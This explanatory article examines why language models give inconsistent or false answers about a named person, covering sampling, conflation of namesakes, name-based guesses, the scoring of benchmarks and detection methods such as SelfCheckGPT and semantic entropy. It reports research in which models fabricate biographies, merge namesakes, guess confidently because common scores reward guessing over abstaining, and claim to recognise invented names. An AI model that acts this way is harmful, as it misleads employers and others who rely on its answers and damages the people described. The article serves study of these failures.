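# Inconsistency in what language models say about a named person

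## What does it mean to ask a language model who someone is?

A language model is a program that produces text by prediction, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Anyone can type a name into such a chatbot and ask who the person is. The chatbot usually replies with a short, fluent biography that gives a profession, a birthplace and perhaps an employer or a date of birth. If the user asks again, rewords the question or switches to another chatbot, some of those details may change.

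Employers, journalists and officials who need background on someone have an obvious reason to ask a language model, but how often they do is less clear. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) assume that someone deciding whether to hire a candidate increasingly begins with a model's answer, and they call this a premise rather than a result. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (2026) reports that more than 95% of US employers run pre-employment background checks and that a growing share rely on automated systems, but an automated check need not involve asking a chatbot who the applicant is.

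The evidence about people who want to look themselves up is firmer. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) surveyed 155 EU residents recruited through an online panel. Sixty percent expressed interest in a free tool that would show what a model generates about them, and another 20% were possibly interested. *Website "In the Weights" shows whether AI models know who you are* (The Decoder) describes a public website that already offers something similar.

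### How the answer comes about

A model writes text one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. "Right", "around" and "back" are all plausible endings, so the choice has an element of randomness, and the same question can get different answers. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most likely piece.

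Teresa Corvani, an invented example, is a 46-year-old physiotherapist in Hull, in the north of England, where she was born. Her surname comes from an Italian grandfather, but she speaks no Italian. She appears on the web only twice, on her clinic's staff page and in a local newspaper's item about a charity swim. If a user asks about her and the answer so far reads "Teresa Corvani was born in", the model might give "Italy" a probability of 60% and "England" 40%. With sampling, about six runs in ten will wrongly put her birth in Italy, and at temperature zero every run will. The model computes each next piece of text from what it has already written, so "Italy" makes an Italian town more likely, and the town then makes an Italian university more likely.

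The probabilities depend on the weights, the billions of numbers that hold what a model has learned. During training, the model predicts missing words in an enormous quantity of text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly as it goes. OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the text, though Staufer and Morehouse review research showing that the right prompts can make models reproduce rare strings from their training data. Nobody can look up Corvani in the weights. Anything the model learned about her shows only in how the probabilities change when her name appears. After training, the weights stay fixed. Developers release them as dated versions, called snapshots, and occasionally replace an old snapshot with a new one.

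Recall is when a model answers from its weights alone. Many chatbots can also fetch web pages or documents and answer from those, which is called retrieval. The model generates its answer the same way in both cases, but retrieval adds the fetched text to the text that the model continues. The same chatbot may do either, depending on the question and the settings. Li and Shi point out that recall matters even when search is available, because it determines what a model says before any search runs and what it answers when no search is triggered.

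### A name is not a person

The question "Who is Teresa Corvani?" identifies a person only by name, and several people may share that name. First names alone are widely shared. In the 2020 census, 16% of American men had one of the ten most common male first names, and a little under 8% of women had one of the ten most common female first names, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). The bureau counted first and last names separately, so its tables do not show how many people share a full name. Wikipedia gives some idea, but only for notable people. *Namesakes* (2021), a dataset of ambiguous names, counted more than 20 Wikipedia entries under "Michael Jackson" and noted that some names have hundreds. No such list covers private people who share a name.

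Another difficulty is that one person can go by several names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Barack Obama" and "President Obama", which refer to the same man, while "Obama" alone could also mean Michelle Obama.

Skill with spelling doesn't help when two people have exactly the same name. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a test built on historical figures from the Mongol world, included five pairs of records in which two different people had identical names. Five models that saw only the names got none of the five pairs right. Five pairs is a tiny sample, but identical names logically can't separate two people, so the information that does has to come from somewhere else. Li and Shi supply it in the question, which always gives a name followed by a role, an employer and a field, for instance a Wei Zhang who is a professor of mathematics at MIT.

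Most people who ask a chatbot about someone supply less than that, and a chatbot could reply by asking which Teresa Corvani they mean. Models do this only some of the time. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on questions that left out what they referred to. The models asked for clarification about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they were less accurate than usual but expressed no more doubt. Those were general questions, so the rate for names could well be different.

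*When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested names more directly, though it gave the models a labelling task instead of asking them who someone was. It used short texts about ordinary people who shared their names with 995 celebrities. One text said only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a small vegetable garden. The models had to label the person's occupation from the text alone, or answer that it could not be determined. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17% of these texts and never did the equivalent for invented names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in the celebrity's occupation. When the researchers added a sentence warning that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure, Luna's rate fell to zero. Luna's errors therefore came from treating the person as the celebrity, which a reader could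 not tell from the label alone.

### Five things the answer can be

**Correct facts.** The answer may describe Corvani as a physiotherapist in Hull who once swam for charity. A model using retrieval can say this if its search finds the right pages, but a model relying on recall must have learned something about her from two obscure pages in training, which is unlikely. Li and Shi asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities, and counted how many models produced at least one specific, true fact that could not be guessed. Gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 0.12, or about four models in 36, and a physiotherapist with one newspaper item should score lower. If the user's question already mentions a physiotherapist in Hull, Li and Shi would give no credit for an answer saying that she treats patients in Yorkshire, because a model could guess that from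 the question.

**Fabrication.** The answer may instead describe her as a labour economist who published a book in 2011, when no Teresa Corvani ever wrote one. A fabrication is a specific false statement that the model has made up, which many people call a hallucination. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how it can arise in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In that model, a circuit that is on by default produces the reply that there is not enough information. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a competing signal that suppresses the circuit, and the model answers. The model declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known" signal, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same misfire can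 happen without interference when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. On this account, a name that appears a handful of times in the training text, like Corvani's, could be riskier to ask about than one that never appears. The evidence comes from one model, which newer ones have since surpassed.

**Conflation.** Suppose there are two other Teresa Corvanis, a ceramicist born in Faenza in 1951 and a rower who competed for Switzerland. An answer that says the physiotherapist was born in Faenza and rowed for Switzerland merges three lives, though each statement is true of one of the three women. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found a real case in a biography of "Dick Hanley" by Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open-weight model. The biography gave a swimmer's birth date and an American football figure's death date. A standard accuracy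 check, which splits a text into single facts and verifies each against Wikipedia, scored the biography at 100%.

Chiang and Lee therefore grouped the facts that a reader would take to be about one individual and checked the whole group against one person's page. For 500 shared names, with an average of 4.6 Wikipedia entries each, the revised scores of two open-weight models were 8% to 16% lower than the standard ones. These models were writing from retrieved pages, so retrieval alone does not prevent conflation. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) saw the same merging in *AmbigDocs* when they gave models documents about several people with the same name and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated.

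Sometimes the whole answer is about the same wrong person. The text is internally consistent, but the two people are merged when it is taken to describe the person the user meant. In September 2026, a German court dealt with a similar case, in which Google's AI Mode had answered searches about a local doctor with true facts about another man (Forrester, *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer*, 2026).

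In a **name-based default**, the model has no information about Corvani and answers from the sound of her name: born in Italy, native speaker of Italian, female. The last of these is right, so an answer can be correct about a person without containing any information about her. Staufer and Morehouse call this pattern "name-cue overestimation". They included 100 synthetic names in their tests because anything a model says about a person who doesn't exist has to come from the name or from general habit. Current models still fall back on defaults, even when instructed not to. In Wang and Song's tests, the correct label for texts without any evidence of gender was "cannot determine", but GPT-5.6 Luna supplied a gender in about 32% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 14% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 7%.

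**Abstention.** The chatbot may reply that it has no reliable information about a Teresa Corvani. For a private person this is often the best available answer, although it is ambiguous. OpenAI says that it trains its models to avoid responding to requests for private or sensitive information about individuals, so a refusal can reflect a rule about privacy as well as an absence of knowledge. Nor does every model abstain when it should. Asked whether they recognised an invented name, and told not to guess, Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to in 5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 14.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 19.9%. (Wang and Song had removed only the names of notable people, so a few of these names may have obscure real bearers.)

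A single paragraph can contain several of these, such as a correct profession, a birthplace taken from a namesake and a university the model made up. Except for abstention, they all read alike, so a reader needs facts about the person from outside the answer to tell them apart. Corvani has those facts, but an employer who asks about her probably does not.

### Four ways of comparing answers

Two answers about Corvani can differ because of several different changes, and each calls for its own comparison.

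| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat consistency | Only the occasion of asking | Model, snapshot and words |
| Paraphrase consistency | The words, with the meaning kept | Model and snapshot |
| Cross-model agreement | The model | The words |
| Successive snapshots | The dated version of one model | The words |

One answer from each of two chatbots is almost no evidence of whether their models differ. If one answers that Corvani was born in Italy and the other answers England, users readily conclude that the models disagree about her. But two runs of the earlier model, which answers Italy 60% of the time and England 40%, will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. If a second model answers England 60% of the time and Italy 40%, single answers from the two models will differ 52% of the time. Users would have to run both models repeatedly to see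 that one leans towards Italy and the other towards England.

Small changes in phrasing can also strongly influence what a model produces, so Staufer and Morehouse used up to five phrasings for each of the 50 attributes they tested. Their confidence score rises when the answers to those phrasings converge, so it reflects paraphrase consistency more than repeat consistency, and it does not measure accuracy. The researchers could not see the probabilities behind the answers of three of the eight models, including GPT-5, so they counted each of those answers as a vote. They advise caution in comparing models.

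The effect of a new snapshot is the hardest to separate from other causes of inconsistency, because a developer can replace the model without changing the chatbot's name. Suppose Corvani asks a chatbot in March where she was born and it answers England, then she asks again in September and it answers Italy. A new snapshot could explain the change, but the old one could also have given both answers by chance if it splits 60–40 between them. If the chatbot searches the web, the answer may have changed because her clinic took down its staff page over the summer. To show that the new snapshot caused the change, someone would have to ask both snapshots the identical question many times with search switched off, which is possible only while the developer still offers the older one.

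## Why does the same question about the same person get different answers?

Suppose that nothing about the question changes: the same snapshot receives exactly the same text, with search switched off. The answers can still differ, mostly because the software picks each piece of text at random. How much they differ depends on how widely the model spreads its probabilities, and for people who rarely appear in the training text the spread can be very wide. (Two users who type the same words may not be sending the same text, because a chatbot can add a user's saved instructions or earlier messages to the question.)

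### What temperature changes

At each step the model computes a score for every possible next piece of text. The software divides each score by the temperature, T, and converts the results into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the probability each piece would have at T = 1, raising it to the power 1/T, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

In the earlier example, the model gave "Italy" a probability of 0.6 and "England" 0.4 as Teresa Corvani's birthplace. A temperature of 0.5 raises each probability to the power of 1/0.5, or 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52, so the probability of "Italy" becomes 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69, and that of "England" about 0.31. At temperature zero, the power would require dividing by zero, so the software picks the option with the highest score instead.

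| Temperature | "Italy" | "England" | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 21% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes answers repeat more often because it raises the probability of whichever answer is already most likely. Here that answer is the wrong country. If "England" had been the most likely answer, temperature zero would have given the right country every time.

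Even programmers can no longer change the temperature on some newer models. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5 mini rejected a temperature of 0.2 with an error message that it supports only the default value of 1. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. Anyone who asks these models about a person gets sampled answers.

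### Why the probabilities spread out for little-known people

When a model doesn't know a fact about a person, it may guess, and its guesses can differ each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test in which the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's authors. They told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts in May 2025, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

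Three answers from one model, since surpassed, are only an illustration, but they are close to what pure guessing would produce. If a model gave all 365 dates the same probability, three runs would produce three different dates 99% of the time and include the right one less than 1% of the time. At temperature zero, the model would repeat a single date, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can't work it out from patterns as it can with spelling. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, compares the task to labelling photos of pets with the pets' birthdays, which no algorithm could learn to do. A surname does offer a clue to a birthplace, though in Corvani's case the clue is misleading. A model could therefore call her Italian in most of its answers and still give a different date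 of birth nearly every time.

Kalai and his co-authors use this to derive a lower bound on errors. The bound applies to a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. They assume that the training text contains no false statements.

1. Some facts appear in the training text only once. A private person's date of birth might appear in a single obituary, while Einstein's appears many times.
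2. The mathematician Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be completely new. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of further birthday statements of the same kind would concern people whose birthdays are missing from it.
3. A base model learns to imitate such text, including how often the text states a date instead of admitting ignorance. When someone asks about the missing people, it therefore produces dates, and 364 out of 365 possible dates are wrong.

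The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts seen once is used to estimate how many facts the training text lacks, but the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. Let s be the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, N the number of training examples and E the number of possible wrong answers to a question. Then, with a probability of at least 99%,

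error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability a model gives to its likelier answers and how often those answers occur in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes δ towards zero. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly and its δ would be large.

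An earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), proved a version without questions or "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) restates their finding in terms of missing facts: a calibrated model fabricates at a rate roughly equal to the probability that real text would state a fact absent from the training text.

The bound describes an average over many people, so it can't predict what a model will answer about Corvani. It also leaves some fabrications unexplained. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a newer version of the argument, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that follow-up experiments largely support the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training text. But they also point to academic publications, which usually appear in many places, such as CVs and reference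 lists. The bound for them should be low, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of fabrication. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, so a model can get a fact wrong even when the training text repeats it.

### Why further training leaves guesses in place

After the first stage of training, developers could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever its probabilities are widely spread. This only partly works, which Kalai and his co-authors blame on how the field scores models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, can expect a higher score than one that abstains. Kalai and his co-authors reviewed ten influential tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial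 credit.

On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Scores that penalise errors would change the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so abstaining is better. Without a penalty, the same guess scores 0.6 points on average.

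Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy in which the model answered each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. (The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.) A developer who adopted the remedy would rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

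This is good evidence that common scores favour guessing. It doesn't show how much those scores shaped the models people use, because the study didn't compare otherwise identical models trained under different scoring rules.

### How a half-familiar name triggers an answer

Developers train models to abstain, with very uneven results. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a 2026 study, gave 57 models 200 invented names of microbes and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The share of fabricated answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. Both are small models, so size alone can't account for the difference. Asking about an invented person is a similar task, because the model again has to detect that it has learned nothing about the name.

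Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found part of the mechanism behind that detection in Gemma 2, a family of small open-weight models from Google. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They searched for features, patterns of activity inside the network that respond to one recognisable kind of thing. One feature responded almost only to known entities and another almost only to unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

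Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while asking the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. The model declined almost every question when they strengthened the "unknown" feature, and far fewer when they removed it. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could cause the model to fabricate answers. For example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when they strengthened the feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

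Anthropic's 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found a related mechanism, in which the model refuses by default and a familiar name can switch the refusal off. The company's technical account, on its research site Transformer Circuits Thread, compares the model's responses with and without the chat format. Given only the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", but in the chat format it declined to answer. Inventing an answer was the natural way to continue the sentence, and assistant training had added a mechanism that suppresses this.

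The researchers also traced a case in which the model failed to decline even though they had not interfered with it. They asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist known for his deep-learning work, and the model named a famous paper in that field that he did not write. Several of the "known" features that had responded to Michael Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined without any interference.

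Recognising a name and recalling a fact about the person are therefore partly separate processes, and recognition can stop a model from refusing before it has recalled anything. Kalai's dissertation may be another example. In May 2025, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 4 Scout each gave a wrong title that would suit a machine-learning researcher. Nobody examined the inside of those models while they answered, so the cause remains a guess.

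This may also explain why a chatbot sometimes answers a question and sometimes declines to answer the same one. Claude's refusals usually began with "I", as in "I apologize", so the first word sampled could determine whether it answered. If the model gave "I" a probability of 0.7 after a question about a half-familiar name, it would state something about the person in about three runs out of ten. Neither group tested this with repeated runs.

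Neither study describes the whole mechanism. In the Claude experiments, strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The researchers also had to change features far beyond their ordinary strength to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

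Identical questions often get different answers even with sampling turned off. One cause is rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of significant digits, so the result of adding several numbers can depend on the order. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again gives 1,000. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010.

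Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order changes from one run to the next. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that the unpredictable order in which graphics chips finish parallel calculations is mostly not the cause, though this was a common explanation. A graphics chip that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

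The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch is larger when the server is busy. When a batch is small, the software may divide the additions for one request among several parts of the chip so that none is idle. In a large batch, it may give each request's additions to one part. The two methods add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. No text passes from one user's request to another's, but someone who asks about Corvani at a busy hour may get slightly different scores from someone who asks at night.

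Such tiny differences change the model's choice only when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. They could reverse a lead of 50.001% to 49.999%, but not one of 60% to 40%. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the two answers can diverge further.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", about the American physicist, to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) long. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence giving Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split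 later into at least 72.

Queens is part of New York City, so the first split did not change the facts. Thinking Machines Lab counted different texts, not contradictions, so the 80 texts are not necessarily 80 different accounts of Feynman's life. It did not test an obscure person. The model's flatter probabilities for such a person should produce near-ties more often, and some would be between incompatible facts, such as two dates of birth.

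Besides batch size, the number or version of the graphics chips can also alter answers significantly, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. An early rounding difference can change the steps that follow and eventually how often the model is right.

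### Making answers repeat exactly

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by rewriting the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical. The company measured the slowdown on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, running on one graphics chip. Answering 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the ordinary software. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

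When a system serves many users at once, a single request that must be repeatable can force the whole batch through the slower software and cut its output by 56%, according to *LLM-42* (2026). The paper suggests that this may be why developers use deterministic serving, which returns the same output for the same input, mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) describes a faster method that controls the size and shape of batches and keeps the fast software. It processed 15% to 324% more text in the same time than the batch-independent approach.

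Even the modes that developers call deterministic don't always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used open-source program, in two set-ups each. They varied the batches, the way the software divided up a prompt and its reuse of earlier work, and checked whether the model's scores stayed identical to the last digit. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four set-ups passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. A mismatch in the scores doesn't necessarily change the words, because rounding differences matter only when candidate words are nearly tied. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

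Sampling can also produce exactly the same answer every time if the software starts from the same random numbers. Corvani's birthplace would then always be Italy or always be England, depending on those numbers. Qin and colleagues state that their definition of determinism does not require correctness. A system can meet it and still compute something other than what the model's weights specify. Even a system that followed the weights exactly would only repeat whatever they make likely, whether true or false.

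*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and objects to deterministic answers because each one presents one possible answer as if it were the only one the model could give. An employer who receives "Italy" every time would not see that the model gave "England" a 40% probability, and so would have no sign from its answers that Corvani's birthplace was in doubt.

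## How is the variation between repeated answers measured, and how large is it?

To measure how much a model's answers about a person vary, researchers ask it the same question many times and calculate a number from the answers. They have no standard way of doing this. In *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies published since 2019 and found no commonly agreed definition of consistency and no public benchmark that covers all its aspects. Two studies can therefore report different figures for the same amount of variation.

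### Scoring ten answers to one question

Suppose someone asks a model ten times when Teresa Corvani was born. The model gives one date four times, another three times, and three others once each.

The strictest measure is exact match, which requires all ten answers to be the same. These ten fail it, but a single different answer would have been enough to fail. A less strict measure is the share of answers that match the most common one, which is 40% here.

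Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that match. Ten answers form 45 pairs. The four answers that share one date form 6 matching pairs and the three that share another form 3, so 9 of the 45 pairs agree, or 20%. This figure estimates the chance that two further runs would give the same date, so a user who asked twice would get different dates about four times in five. According to Novikova and colleagues, most consistency measures compare pairs of outputs and average the results.

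Entropy measures how widely the answers are spread. If pᵢ is the share of answers that give date i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

For Corvani's ten dates, the entropy is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 2.05 bits. The answers are about as unpredictable as a choice among four equally likely dates.

| How ten answers split | Most common answer | Agreeing pairs | Entropy (bits) |
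|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 80% | 0.47 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 47% | 0.97 |
| 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 40% | 20% | 2.05 |
| All different | 10% | 0% | 3.32 |

Calculating any of these figures doesn't require Corvani's real date of birth, which makes them easy to use, but they can't show whether the most common date is right. They also don't measure how far apart the dates are, so a difference of one day counts the same as a difference of forty years.

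Researchers must first decide which answers count as the same. "4 March 1979" and "March 4, 1979" differ as text but not in meaning, so most recent studies group answers by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. *Ask Again* (2026), a study of lists produced by AI search services, notes that mistakenly splitting one item into two makes runs look less alike, while merging two different items makes them look more alike. Researchers also need a rule for refusals, because ten replies of "I don't know" agree perfectly but contain no date.

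### Comparing whole biographies

Two biographies of the same person are almost never identical word for word, so exact match is useless here. One alternative is to compare the names they mention. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) asked 25 models the same question about genetically modified food 100 times each and, for each pair of answers, divided the number of names that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If one biography of Corvani mentions Hull, Faenza and Bologna and another mentions Hull, Faenza and Padua, they share two names out of four and score 0.5.

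*ConsistencyAI* also measured how close the texts were in meaning, using a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. This works poorly for details about a person. Li and Shi recorded a similar score but left it out of their results because fluent, made-up biographies received credit.

Splitting a biography into claims and checking each one against the other biographies is more informative. If six of nine other biographies also put Corvani's birth in Italy and only one repeats her degree from Bologna, the birthplace has 67% support and the degree 11%. The other eight may contradict the degree or not mention her education, and a method can treat these two cases alike or differently.

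### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this kind of comparison to find fabrications without looking anything up. They reasoned that a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, while invented details change from one answer to the next.

The best-performing version of their method works as follows:

1. The model writes a passage about a person at temperature zero.
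2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. For each sentence in the original passage, a language model reads each of the 20 others and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.
4. The average of the 20 results is the sentence's score. If 14 passages fail to support "Corvani was born in Faenza" and 6 support it, the score is 14/20, or 0.7. A higher score means that the sentence is more likely to be false.

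This version counts a sentence as unsupported when a passage doesn't mention what it says, so a true but rarely mentioned detail can look like a fabrication. Another version uses a smaller program that considers only whether a passage implies the sentence or contradicts it. It performed almost as well and needed much less computation.

Manakul and colleagues tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people with long Wikipedia articles. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely wrong. The researchers then measured how well each method ranked sentences containing errors above accurate ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores 73, the percentage of sentences that contained an error. SelfCheckGPT scored 93, while the best method based on GPT-3's own probabilities scored just under 88.

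It was much harder to pick out seriously wrong sentences in passages that were otherwise partly accurate. SelfCheckGPT scored 53 on this task, against 30 for random ranking. When the researchers replaced the 20 extra passages with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, the score rose to 65, so checking a reliable source, where one exists, works better than asking the model again.

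These results come from a model that made an error in nearly three out of four sentences. Newer models make errors far less often when writing about people with long Wikipedia articles. The experiment includes no data on private people like Corvani, who have no article.

### Semantic entropy

Manakul and colleagues compared passages that might cover different subjects. One biography may describe a person's family and the next their career, without any disagreement about the facts. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided this by turning each claim into a question. Their procedure for biographies had five steps:

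1. GPT-4 wrote a biography, and a language model split it into separate claims, such as "Corvani was born in Faenza".
2. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, such as "Where was Teresa Corvani born?"
3. GPT-4 answered each question three times.
4. A language model grouped the three answers and the original claim by meaning. Two answers belonged together only if each implied the other, given the question.
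5. The researchers calculated the entropy of the groups and averaged it over all the questions about that claim. A high average marked the claim as a likely fabrication.

Semantic entropy is ordinary entropy calculated over these groups. Where a model's probabilities are available, the probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it. GPT-4's were not available at the time, so the researchers used the share of answers in each group. If GPT-4 answered Faenza, Bologna and Hull to the birthplace question, the groups would contain two, one and one answers, including the original claim, and the entropy would be 1.5 bits. (Farquhar and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers for the same spread. Corvani's ten birth dates come to 1.42 on their scale instead of 2.05.)

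With four answers to each question, the score for a question can take only five values (0, 0.81, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits), although averaging over several questions produces values in between.

The biography test covered 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but few other biographies online, which makes them closer to ordinary people than most subjects of such tests. The researchers labelled 150 claims by hand as true or false. Semantic entropy separated the two better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. It also did better overall than a method that showed the model several alternative answers before asking, though that method did slightly better once the 20% most suspect claims were removed.

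A larger test used five sets of questions and six open-weight models. A randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy, meaning more uncertainty, than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time on average. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, and guessing would give 50%.

Grouping answers by meaning also caused some errors. Llama 2 Chat 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 once and 1 October 1998 twice. The method put the year and the full date in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a fabrication. The same error could happen with a person's date of birth.

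Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They state that it doesn't catch errors a model makes consistently, such as those learned from its training text.

### What later work has changed

Asking every question several times takes a lot of computation, which later methods reduce. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes small classifiers, called probes, that estimate semantic entropy or detect fabrications from activity inside the model instead of from many sampled answers. Probes require access to that activity, so someone who uses a closed model such as GPT-5 through a website can't apply them.

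Other studies have weakened the assumption that a model's answers differ from run to run when it makes up facts. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama 3 8B Instruct produced identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its fabrications on one set of questions, so no measure of disagreement could have caught them. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. In *HACK* (2025), semantic entropy rated even more of the Mistral models' fabrications as certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that entropy has this weakness because it compares an answer with the model's other possible answers and doesn't check it against the facts.

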